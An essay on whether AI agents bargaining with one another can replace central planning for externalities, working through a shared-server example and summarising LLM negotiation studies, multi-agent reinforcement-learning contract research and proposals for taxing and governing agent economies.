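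AI makes it easier to search for a partner, because an agent can ask for many quotes at once and read every review. But it can also make more work for those who receive the requests. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, AI makes it almost effortless to write a tailored cover letter, so employers receive far more of them and have more trouble picking the right candidate. The letter also no longer shows that the applicant is serious. This congestion is an externality, since no applicant's agent considers the employer's time.

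Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging fees, such as a fee for each post. The web company Cloudflare already lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages, a charge the economists describe as Pigouvian. Easier bargaining may therefore create new work for planners.

An agent also has to know what its user wants. It can learn some of this from conversation and past choices, but people can't always state their preferences fully, and the agent may misread them. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees after interviewing each for less than ten minutes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. An agent would probably find it harder to judge how much a user would pay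 to keep diesel fumes away from a child with asthma than to choose a snowboard.

The saving looks largest in negotiation itself. An agent needs only computing power to negotiate, so it can start haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead while keeping many other negotiations going. The agents in Project Deal made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human intervention.

But if agents with more computing power get better terms, both sides have a reason to buy more of it, and much of the advantage cancels out. On the server, a deal between A and B creates a gain of 4. If each owner spends 2.5 on a better negotiator, together they are worse off than with no deal. Shahidi and colleagues think the price of agents could rise with the stakes, although they expect diminishing returns to better agents.

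AI also makes contracts cheaper to draft, which could make very small ones worthwhile. Copyright is a likely test. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) put the number of licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million, but negotiating separately with each illustrator would probably cost more than most of the licences are worth. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, attribution and payment for individual creators. They also expect the agents to miscoordinate, come into conflict and collude, and would put them under legal and technical supervision.

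Cheaper drafting doesn't remove the problems Williamson described. An agent may cover more contingencies than a lawyer would, but it won't foresee all of them. It also can't make an investment designed for one partner useful to another.

Checking that the other side has kept the agreement is easy when the action leaves a digital record, as jobs on a server do, but measuring diesel fumes still requires sensors. Agents can also make identities easier to verify, but one owner can run many false identities, so there are more to check. Sellers may respond to better shopping agents with more complicated prices, which makes offers harder to compare. For enforcement, Krier hopes that automated escrow (holding the money until both sides have done what they agreed to) and reputation systems will settle most disputes before they reach a court.

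### Planners get cheaper too

Coase remarked in a 1937 footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising within a firm and the cost of using the market. The telephone, for example, makes firms smaller if it cuts market costs by more than organising costs, and larger if it does the reverse. Krier's fifth step needs a similar comparison, because AI can also help a planner.

Krier expects it to. The essay describes networks of agents that give governments detailed, real-time feedback on citizens' preferences and the effects of policies. That feedback would reduce the ignorance that the second step of the argument relies on. One commenter on the essay suggested that central control might work with an AI in charge even if it fails with humans.

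In this example, 100 separate servers each have a pair of agents like A and B. Correcting the harm is worth 4 on each server, or 400 in all. At first a bargain costs 5, so no pair bargains, and one planner can correct the harm on all the servers for 300. The table shows the total gain after running costs.

| Costs | Bargaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A bargain costs 5, the planner 300 | 0 | 100 |
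| AI cuts the cost of a bargain to 1 | 300 | 100 |
| AI also cuts the planner's cost to 60 | 300 | 340 |

Neither Krier nor Shahidi and colleagues estimate both costs. Bargaining may benefit more from AI where the planner is a government, since lobbying and the slow passage of laws are political problems that better software may not solve. This reason is much weaker on a private platform, where the operator can change its fees overnight.

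### When one side has the better agent

On the server, a more skilled agent can only move the payment within its range, despite the common worry that whoever can afford the strongest agent will win every bargain. Skill can shift the payment by at most 4 if A has the right to run jobs (B pays between 4 and 8) and by at most 16 if B has it (A pays between 16 and 32). Who has the right matters more, because A ends with at least 36 if it has the right and at most 16 if it doesn't, however well either agent bargains.

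B can also refuse a bad deal, but only if its agent recognises one. If the agent agrees to pay 9, B ends up worse off than without bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors when nine language models haggled over real cars, houses and electronic devices. Some buyers' agents went over their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost.

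Zhu and colleagues also found large differences in skill, especially among sellers. When the old model GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. But a tough negotiator can lose deals. OpenAI's o3 did best on price in both roles but closed fewer deals than average.

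All these models are now well behind the frontier, and some of the gaps are between models of different generations. Project Deal compared two models of the same generation. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12.

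Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The price differences only move money between people, but missed deals can reduce welfare, unless the Opus agents got to the same goods first.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This is a problem for Krier's expectation that users will abandon agents that serve them badly.

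Krier also argues that agents may become as standard as phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could provide basic agents, much as they provide public defenders, or give people vouchers for computing power. Ten thousand residents could also have their agents bargain with a factory as a group. Shahidi and colleagues add that software costs almost nothing to copy, so good agents need not be scarce in the way good lawyers are. These replies address unequal bargaining skill fairly well, but not unequal wealth. As Krier concedes, a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because the farmer needs cash now.

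Two studies suggest that a better model doesn't always get its owner a better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts, and the researchers tripled the profit margin to see who would take the extra profit. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini claimed a larger share for the buyer. The more capable GPT-5.2 kept the buyer's share fairly stable and left more for the seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain when only one side was fully informed. They reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. The less informed side took more of the gain, which is the opposite of what standard theory predicts.

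These models may have learned to be accommodating, but owners don't have to use accommodating agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and GPT-4o agents with Bayesian agents, which use probability calculations to choose their offers. The GPT-4o agents tended to give away more than they asked for. The Bayesian agents captured the most value, even though the other side often rejected their offers. Telling a language model to be tough may not have the same effect. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. An owner who wants a ruthless negotiator may have to build or train one, which is easier for a large company than for the people it bargains with.

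## Formal contracts between learning agents

Agents trained by reinforcement learning start without any notion of a deal, unlike language models, which have learned from human haggling. Researchers therefore had to build deals into the game. From 2020 onwards they tried gifts, then promises to take particular actions, and then formal contracts, which attach payments to what the agents do. Most of the agents were small neural networks trained from scratch, and later work has largely moved to language-model agents. The main theorem from this period gives the conditions under which bargaining leads to the best outcome, and it doesn't depend on the kind of agent.

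### Gifts

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) put ten agents in a game called Harvest. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow back more slowly when few others are left nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam, which splits a reward of 1 equally among the agents in its range.

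The study compared three ways of funding the gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses what it gives. Under the other two, the agent gives from a separate budget that it can't spend on itself. For this budget, it receives either 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples picked.

Agents with a gift budget did no better than agents without gifts. Both went through a long period of overharvesting, roughly from episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, before they recovered. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a brief dip in performance and reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. All the groups learned to protect the apples by knocking one another out of the game, and the zero-sum group started doing so earlier, so gifts seem to have affected the speed of learning more than the strategy learned.

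Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, explain why one shouldn't expect more from zero-sum gifts in a game that agents play only once. If agent i gives gᵢ and its action in the game earns μᵢ, it ends up with

μᵢ − gᵢ + (the average gift of the other agents).

All the agents choose their actions and gifts at the same time, so one agent's gift can't influence another's action. Whatever action an agent takes, it is better off giving nothing. Adding gifts therefore doesn't change the game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and both agents still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

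Gifts can still help agents reach the better of two equilibria. Wang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt where two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 6. When the agents could give gifts of 10 during training, they learned to hunt together in 21.4% of 1,024 runs, compared with 8.6% without gifts. When a lone hunter lost 10, gifts raised the share from 0% to 19%. When a lone hunter lost 2, gifts reduced it from 25.4% to 22%. Most pairs still ended up foraging, even with gifts. Baumann and colleagues' planner achieved 99% cooperation, though in a milder Stag Hunt.

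The proof does not cover repeated games, where an agent can choose to cooperate only if it received a gift in the last round. The gift is then given in exchange for cooperation, but nothing obliges the agent to follow this policy.

### Promises of actions

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, let agents bind themselves to particular actions. In their test game, also called Gifting, three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must give one of its chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

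If all three players throw their chips away, they tie and each gets a third of the prize. Two players who give each other chips can beat the third and get half each. But a player that gives a chip first may get nothing in return, so throwing chips away is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and ordinary learning agents ended up doing this.

Hughes and colleagues then let the players make deals. At every step, each player can name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two players name the same deal, the game blocks all their other actions, so neither can break it. When two of the three players could make deals, they consistently reached the two-way tie. When all three could, they competed for partners, and the players who signed more deals tended to finish with more chips.

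The prize is 1 whatever the players do, so these deals don't raise total welfare. The pair gains only what the third player loses.

In a second version, players could break their promises. A player that signed a deal had six steps to carry out its part and lost 1 if it failed. This made the deals much harder to learn. Players could avoid the penalty either by keeping their promises or by never signing a deal. Early in training, they acted almost at random and broke most of their promises, so they learned not to sign deals before they could learn to keep them.

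Hughes and colleagues pushed agents into deals during training. Whenever two players were free, the game picked a deal at random and made each of them offer it with at least 50% probability. The agents first signed deals to throw chips away, and later discovered deals to swap them. They swapped fewer chips than agents with unbreakable deals, probably because some players still broke their deals.

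None of these deals includes a payment, so an agent signs only if the promised actions leave it better off. Two players swapping chips can both gain this way, but A would not sign a deal on the shared server, because it loses by cutting back and B has no action to offer in return.

### Adding payments

The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues change the agents' rewards without restricting their actions. A contract θ specifies a transfer θᵢ(s, a) to each agent i for every state s and every combination of actions a. A negative transfer reduces the agent's reward. The transfers always add up to zero across agents, so the contract only moves reward between them. At each step under the contract, agent i receives Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a) instead of its original reward Rᵢ(s, a).

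The agents agree on a contract before they start to play:

1. One agent, the proposer, chooses a contract from a set of possible contracts, called the contract space.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects it.
3. If they all accept, the agents play the game with the transfers added. If any agent rejects, they play the original game.

The game makes the transfers automatically, so an agent can't sign a contract and then refuse to pay.

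The Prisoner's Dilemma contract from the first section, in which each defector pays the other agent 1.5, is an example. The table lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| Actions | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
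| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, an agent gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1, not just 1.5, would make cooperating the better choice, because defecting otherwise gains an agent 1. Neither agent defects, so neither has to make the payment.

Under this kind of formal contract, an agent loses money only if it defects. A gift can't have the same effect because the giver loses the money whatever the other agent does.

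### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises welfare. If only some equilibria maximised welfare, the agents could still end up in a bad one, as most of Wang and colleagues' agents did in Stag Hunt.

To follow the proof, let W\* be the highest welfare that any joint policy can reach, and let Vᵢ⁰ be what agent i gets when the agents play the original game without a contract. There are N agents, and agent 1 is the proposer. The argument goes roughly like this:

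1. Agents' policies depend only on the current state, so after a rejection they play the original game in the same way whatever offer they turned down. Any agent can reject, so none of them accepts a contract that leaves it with less than Vᵢ⁰.
2. The proposer picks a joint policy that achieves W\*. It then writes a contract that makes any agent pay the others a fine for departing from this plan. If the fine is large enough, no agent departs from the plan in equilibrium.
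3. The proposer adds fixed payments that leave each of the other agents with Vᵢ⁰ + ε, where ε is a tiny bonus for signing. They all prefer this to the original game, so they accept. The proposer keeps everything else, which is W\* − (V₂⁰ + … + V_N⁰) − (N − 1)ε.
4. Now suppose that some equilibrium has welfare W below W\*. The other agents get at least their Vᵢ⁰, so the proposer gets at most W − (V₂⁰ + … + V_N⁰). With a small enough ε, it would get more from the contract in step 3, so it would propose that contract instead. The supposed equilibrium therefore isn't one.

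Suppose A may run as many jobs as it likes on the server, and B proposes the contract. B offers A slightly more than the 4 it loses by cutting back to four jobs, with a heavy fine for running any other number. A accepts and ends with just over 36, and B ends with just under −20.

Step 3 is simplest if the agents answer one after another. If two or more answer at the same time, each might reject a good contract because it expects another to reject it anyway.

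### What the theorem assumes

The fine in step 2 depends on what each agent does, so the contract has to be based on something all the agents can observe. If they see only the results, an agent that departs from the plan can blame bad luck. The principal in Ivanov and colleagues' study had a similar problem and had to pay more when it couldn't see whether the agent had worked.

The contract space also has to include large fines and fixed payments. Suppose instead that B can only offer a price for each job A cuts below six. A drops the sixth job for any price above 1 but the fifth only for a price above 3, which B then has to pay for both jobs.

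| B's offer per job cut | Jobs A runs | A ends with | B ends with | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 36 | −24 | 12 |
| Just above 1 | 5 | 36 | −21 | 15 |
| Just above 3 | 4 | 38 | −22 | 16 |

B prefers the lower price, so A runs one job too many. With a fixed payment for the whole cut, B could have gotten A to drop the fifth job without raising the price of the sixth.

The journal version of the paper weakens both assumptions. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) prove that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. They conclude that choosing a contract space involves a trade-off, because a larger space contains better contracts but is harder for learning agents to search.

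The theorem also assumes that the agents know enough about one another's payoffs to work out what each would accept. The proposer needs the values Vᵢ⁰ to set the payments in step 3, and it could offer too little if the other agents have private information about those values.

### Five games and a better way to train

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in two single-move games and three longer ones, with 2, 4 and 8 agents.

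| Game | The social dilemma | What the contract pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Each agent gains by investing less in a shared fund | Agents that invest less pay the others |
| Harvest | Picking from a sparse patch slows regrowth for everyone | Agents that pick from sparse patches pay the others |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | Agents that clean receive payment from the others |
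| Emergency merge | Cars hold up an ambulance where the road narrows | The ambulance pays cars that let it go first |

In each game, the form of the contract is fixed and the proposer chooses only the size of the payment. This contract space is far smaller than the theorem requires. Fixing the form also meant that the researchers had already done some of a planner's work. They knew that picking from a sparse patch was the harmful act in Harvest, so the agents only had to agree on a payment for it. Agents that had to discover what to put in the contract would have a harder task.

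The researchers compared contracting with three alternatives. In joint training, a single learner controls all the agents and maximises their total reward. In separate training, each agent learns to maximise its own reward, without contracts. The third alternative adds gifts to separate training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning handled contracts in simple games but failed in harder ones. To judge a contract, an agent has to predict how all the agents will behave under it, but early in training none of them behaves sensibly under any contract. In Cleanup, for example, a contract that pays for cleaning is useless to the payers until some agent has learned to clean. If the agents learn to reject contracts before then, they get no practice playing under them and never learn what the contracts are worth. Hughes and colleagues had a similar difficulty with breakable promises.

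Christoffersen and colleagues solved this with a training procedure called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. It separates learning to play from learning to bargain:

1. In the first stage there is no bargaining. The training program draws a contract at random for each episode and puts it into force. The agents see its terms and learn to play under them, so that each ends up with a single policy that covers the whole contract space.
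2. In the second stage these policies stay fixed, and the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. They can now compare contracts on the basis of competent play.

MOCA's first stage borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent trains on many weightings of several goals and can then act on whichever weighting it receives. Like the forced offers used by Hughes and colleagues, MOCA makes agents experience contracts they would not yet choose. It does so more thoroughly, because the agents don't bargain at all until they know how to play.

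With MOCA, contracts also raised welfare above what separate training and gifts achieved in the harder games, except in Harvest with two agents, where contracts brought no clear advantage. A likely reason is that two agents hardly face a dilemma there. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents on a similar apple-picking game and gradually increased their number. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing without an agreement, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and their rewards collapsed. With few agents, each one bears a large share of the damage it does, so it has good reason to hold back.

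### The proposer's advantage

Christoffersen and colleagues concede that the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain from it. This happens because the other agents accept any offer that leaves them slightly better off than they would be with no contract (step 3 of the proof).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can keep the fine of 1.5 for defectors and also charge the other agent a fixed fee of 1. Both agents then cooperate, and the proposer ends with 0 and the other agent with −2, the same as if both had defected. The contract raises total welfare by 2, all of which goes to the proposer. Without the fee, each agent would have gained 1.

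In the server example, the agent that proposes the contract determines where the payment falls in its range. Suppose A holds the right to run jobs. If A also proposes, it asks B for almost 8 and ends with 40. If B proposes, B pays just over 4 and A ends with 36. A runs four jobs in both cases.

The proposer's advantage can grow with the number of agents, because the proposer collects the whole group's gains. Agents would then have a strong reason to compete for the role, and could waste some of the gains competing. Choosing the proposer at random would give every agent the same chance, but one agent would still take all the gains each time, and somebody would have to run the draw.

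Limiting the contract space is another way to protect the other agents. If contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma must treat both agents alike, the proposer can't charge a fee and the two share the gain equally. But the same restriction would block any deal on the server when A holds the right to run jobs. A would reject a contract that charged both agents the same price per job, since it would only cost A money.

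Letting both agents propose contracts can lead to an inefficient outcome, and Christoffersen and colleagues give an example. This might happen, for instance, if two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma name contracts at the same moment and a contract takes effect only if both name it. If each names the contract that gives it the whole gain, there is no deal and both get −2. An agent that switched to the other's contract would still get −2, so neither has a reason to switch. The proof avoids this standoff by letting only one agent make an offer, but the resulting division is extremely unequal.

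### The smallest transfer that works

A contract in a long game may have to specify a payment for every combination of actions in every state. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, consider a much simpler agreement in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The agents agree on s once, before the game begins, and don't need to list the harmful actions.

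Agents that share rewards will cooperate only if each gives away enough of its own. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other agent 3, while defecting gives the agent itself 1. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. An agent then gets s from defecting and 3(1 − s) from cooperating, so it prefers to cooperate when s is below 3/4. Each agent therefore has to give away more than a quarter of its reward. If both cooperate, each earns 3 and the transfers cancel out.

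Suppose there are n agents and a cooperator's benefit of 3 is split evenly among the others. Each of them returns only (1 − s)/(n − 1) of its share to the cooperator, so the limit falls to 3/(3 + n − 1).

| Number of agents | Largest share each can keep |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 3% |

A hundred agents would have to give away almost everything they earn, which few owners would accept. Agents can keep more when each one mainly affects a few others. If the agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only its neighbour on one side, each agent can keep 75% of its reward and pass the rest back to the neighbour that helps it, however large the circle is. If the benefit reaches everyone but halves with each step around the circle, agents who share only with their nearest neighbours can keep about 43% of their rewards, even in very large groups.

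Finding the best pattern of transfers is harder when the game has no such structure. Willis and colleagues used a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints. The number of constraints roughly doubles with each additional agent. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17, with the time about tripling for each agent added. For 30 agents, just writing down the game would require around 30 billion numbers.

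The researchers can't calculate the limit in games such as Harvest, so in their 2025 study they estimated it by training. They started with agents that had learned to be selfish and made them share more and more of their reward until the total stopped improving. In one game with seven agents, the total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when it kept 29%, and sharing more brought no further gain. This sharp change suggests that agreeing to share slightly too little could lose much of the benefit.

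Some agents may refuse to sign a sharing rule even if it gives them the right incentives. On the server, if A and B each keep half of their own payoff and pass on the other half, A runs four jobs because it bears half of B's loss, and both end with 8. A had 36 without the agreement, so B would have to pay it at least 28 in advance. B would gain by paying anything below 32, since the sharing rule raises its payoff from −24 to 8. The net effect is the same as in the direct deal, where B pays between 4 and 8, but B needs far more money at the start.

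## The case for using both: rules from above, contracts below

Contracts between agents depend heavily on rules set from outside. In the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, the game determined what happened without a contract, who made the offer and how payments moved. On the shared server, A and B can bargain only after someone has decided whether A may run jobs freely. A third position is that a planner should define the rights, the liability for harm and the defaults (what happens if nobody makes a deal), and the agents should contract with one another within those rules.

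Human markets already combine rules from above with contracts below. Hadfield and Koh point out that even voluntary trade depends on property and contract law, and that trading through an agent also depends on agency law. Deryugina and colleagues found that many environmental disputes that looked suitable for bargaining ended up in court, often because the two sides disagreed about whether the polluter had a right to pollute. A government can therefore make bargaining much easier or harder even if it levies no tax.

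### What the centre would do

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, partly sealed off from the human economy. They think market incentives and central oversight can work together at different scales. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. They can settle this without a planner knowing which user wants it more. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

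The planner decides how much currency everyone starts with. Tomašev and colleagues suggest equal amounts, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. They concede that a more capable agent may still get more out of the same budget. The planner would also verify identities, set communication standards and write liability law. AI overseers would watch the market and enforce simple rules, automated adjudicators could freeze a suspicious transaction, and human experts would handle the hardest cases.

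Many of the same researchers, joined by Krier, give the centre a larger role in a later proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025). They worry that general intelligence might first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They want safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, outside regulation and a carefully designed market. In that market, agents would use smart contracts, programs that release a payment once the work passes a check, and would have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work.

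The planner would also tax externalities. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else, so it would pay a fee that rises the more closely its text matches what the database already holds. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage spam. This tax would also make bargaining more expensive.

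Two later proposals borrow more directly from legal systems. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), agents check proposed tasks against a central, machine-readable charter. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a registry identifies the legal person responsible for each agent's losses, and an automatic legal check can block an action before the agent takes it. The parties can still divide losses between themselves, for example by agreeing in advance on the damages for a breach.

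| Proposal | Tasks for the centre | Tasks for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Virtual Agent Economies* | Liability law, identities, standards, starting budgets, oversight | Bidding, negotiating, compensating those who give way |
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Entry requirements, taxes on externalities, bonds, monitoring, emergency halts | Trading with one another and delegating tasks |
| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | Charter, adjudication, records of every negotiation | Negotiating and carrying out tasks |
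| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Registry, checks before each action, evidence for courts | Dividing losses and fixing damages |

Liability is harder to assign than these lists suggest. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign it. The law could hold a registered person or company responsible for everything an agent does, but it rarely makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Alternatively, the agent could become a legal person with assets that a court can seize, but then others would have little reason to rely on its promises if it owned few assets.

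Copying an agent's skill raises another question about rights. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated 16 providers of route planning and an exact copy of each one's planning skill. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and collected its own pay. Under a second, the copy was licensed capacity, and the original's owner collected the pay. Under a third, it was a successor that shared the original's duties. All 64 tasks ran identically under the three sets of rules, with the same completion times, but the rules changed who owed the work and who received the money.

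The simulation shows that the technical facts alone can't settle who owes what, though it wasn't designed to show which rules work best. If A copies itself on the server, the copy might have its own right to run jobs or might share A's. Until somebody decides which, B doesn't know how much protection it gets by paying A.

### Correcting the same harm twice

A planner that sets rights and also taxes the harm can end up with too few jobs being run, because the agents may go on bargaining after the tax is in place. With a tax of 4 a job, A runs four jobs. The fourth is worth 5 to A before tax and 1 after it, so B can pay A just over 1 to drop it. The third is worth 3 to A after tax, which is less than the 4 of harm it does to B, so B pays A to drop that one too. The second is worth 5 to A after tax, more than B would pay to remove it, so the agents stop at two jobs.

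Cutting from four jobs to two costs A 4 and saves B 8. The table assumes that B pays 6, the midpoint.

| Arrangement | Jobs | A ends with | B ends with | Treasury collects | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax to the treasury, no bargain | 4 | 16 | −16 | 16 | 16 |
| Tax to the treasury, then a bargain | 2 | 18 | −14 | 8 | 12 |
| Tax to B | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A and B together gain 4 from the bargain, but the treasury loses 8. Welfare falls to 12, the same as with no correction. The tax has created a new externality on whoever benefits from the revenue. If B receives the tax instead, it is a payment from one bargainer to the other and cancels out of their joint gain, so they have no reason to go below four jobs.

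James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine raised this problem in 1962. MacKenzie and Ohndorf (2015), in *Coasean Bargaining in the Presence of Pigouvian Taxation*, quote their argument that "unilaterally imposed taxes and subsidies" can't produce full efficiency while any marginal externality remains. On the server, B still loses 4 from the last taxed job, so it has a reason to pay A. Ralph Turvey developed the point a year later in *On Divergences between Social Cost and Private Cost*, warning that resources may be put to the wrong use if A pays a tax "which is not received as damages or compensation by B".

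William Baumol, who defended Pigou's approach in 1972, conceded that a tax could be "too much of a good thing" when few parties are involved. He thought this hardly mattered in practice, because most pollution affects too many people for them to bargain. On the server, high transaction costs likewise keep bargaining from changing the tax's result. If a bargain costs 5, A and B won't make one to gain 4, so A stays at four jobs.

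AI negotiators weaken this defence by lowering the cost of bargaining. If a bargain costs only 1, A and B make the deal, and welfare after that cost is 11, lower than with neither a tax nor a bargain. The market in *Distributional AGI Safety* could have this problem, since it combines taxes on externalities with contracts between agents. In the shared database case, the fee already makes an agent write less, and other users might pay it to write even less.

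A policy can even prompt bargaining that then makes the policy excessive. In *Policy Instrument Choice with Coasean Provision of Public Goods*, Costello and Kotchen (2020) note that a new tax or limit can clarify who is entitled to what. They cite the dispute between a doctor and a confectioner in Coase's 1960 article, where the two could begin to bargain only after a court had ruled for the doctor.

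### Choosing between a tax and a cap

Bargaining usually corrects only part of the harm when there are several victims. In Costello and Kotchen's model, each victim pays only for its own benefit and ignores what a cut in pollution does for the others. They ask how a regulator should respond when it can either tax pollution or cap the total by auctioning permits.

In the server example, suppose B is replaced by two agents that each lose 2 per job and don't combine their payments. Neither will pay A more than 2 to drop a job, even though each job causes a total loss of 4.

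| Policy | Jobs before bargaining | Jobs after bargaining | Welfare, ignoring transaction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Tax of 2 a job | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Tax of 4 a job | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Cap of four jobs | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The usual tax of 4 is now too high. Costello and Kotchen show that the best tax is the marginal harm minus what private parties would pay to avoid it, both measured at the best level of pollution. Here the best tax is 4 − 2 = 2. In the original example, B would pay the full 4, so the best tax is zero.

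The cap doesn't need adjusting. The fourth job is worth 5 to A, and no victim will pay that much to stop it. Under the tax, the treasury bears part of the cost of each deal, because A stops paying tax on the jobs it drops. Under the cap, a victim that wants fewer jobs has to pay the full price of a permit. If the cap is too loose, victims can still improve the outcome by buying permits and leaving them unused.

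The polluter and its victims nevertheless prefer the tax when the regulator has ignored bargaining. In the original example with one victim, if the planner sells four permits at 4 each, A ends with 16 and B with −16. With a tax of 4 followed by a bargain, they end with 18 and −14. Both owners would therefore lobby for the less efficient policy. If the regulator has allowed for bargaining, polluters still prefer the tax, which is now lower, but victims prefer the cap because under it they don't pay for any of the reduction.

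A regulator's uncertainty about how much polluters gain can strengthen the case for a tax. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, under this uncertainty, a tax works better than a cap if polluters' marginal gain falls faster with each extra unit of pollution than the marginal harm rises. A cap works better if the marginal harm rises faster, because the harm from a wrong quantity then grows quickly.

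Costello and Kotchen add bargaining to this comparison. Let κ be the rate at which the marginal gain falls, γ the rate at which the marginal harm rises, and β the share of the marginal harm that private parties would pay to avoid. The tax is then better if

β > (γ − κ)/(2γ).

Suppose that as pollution increases, the marginal harm rises twice as fast as the marginal gain falls. Without bargaining, the regulator should choose a cap, but once victims will pay polluters more than a quarter of the marginal harm to cut pollution, it should choose a tax. Under a tax alone, pollution swings too widely when the polluters' gains turn out higher or lower than expected. Bargaining dampens these swings because victims offer more for a cut when pollution is high and less when it is low.

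These results are theoretical, and they assume that bargaining is equally easy under both policies. Costello and Kotchen acknowledge that a permit market may make bargaining easier, since victims can buy permits on a central platform instead of negotiating with each polluter.

### Who should receive the revenue

Paying the tax to B prevents the double correction only if the payment depends on the number of jobs. With a fixed grant of 16, A and B could cut to two jobs to save tax and still keep the grant, and the treasury would collect only 8 in tax to fund it.

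Compensating B for every job has its own drawback. In the earlier case where B can move to another machine at a loss of 10, the best plan is for B to leave and A to run six jobs. But if B receives 4 for each job, the payments fully offset the harm, so B has no reason to leave on its own. The table shows the outcome and total welfare in each case if the planner leaves the tax in place.

| | Tax goes to the treasury | Tax goes to B |
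|---|---|---|
| A and B can't bargain | B leaves, A runs four jobs: 22 | B stays, A runs four jobs: 16 |
| A and B can bargain freely | B leaves, A runs four jobs: 22 | B leaves, A runs six jobs: 26 |

When they can bargain and B receives the tax, A can pay B between 10 and 20 to leave and give up its claim to the tax, and both gain. The revenue should therefore go to the victim if the two can bargain easily, and to the treasury if they can't. Baumol had large groups in mind when he argued against compensating victims for each unit of harm. Deryugina and colleagues note that he made an exception for fixed payments, which don't weaken a victim's reason to avoid the harm.

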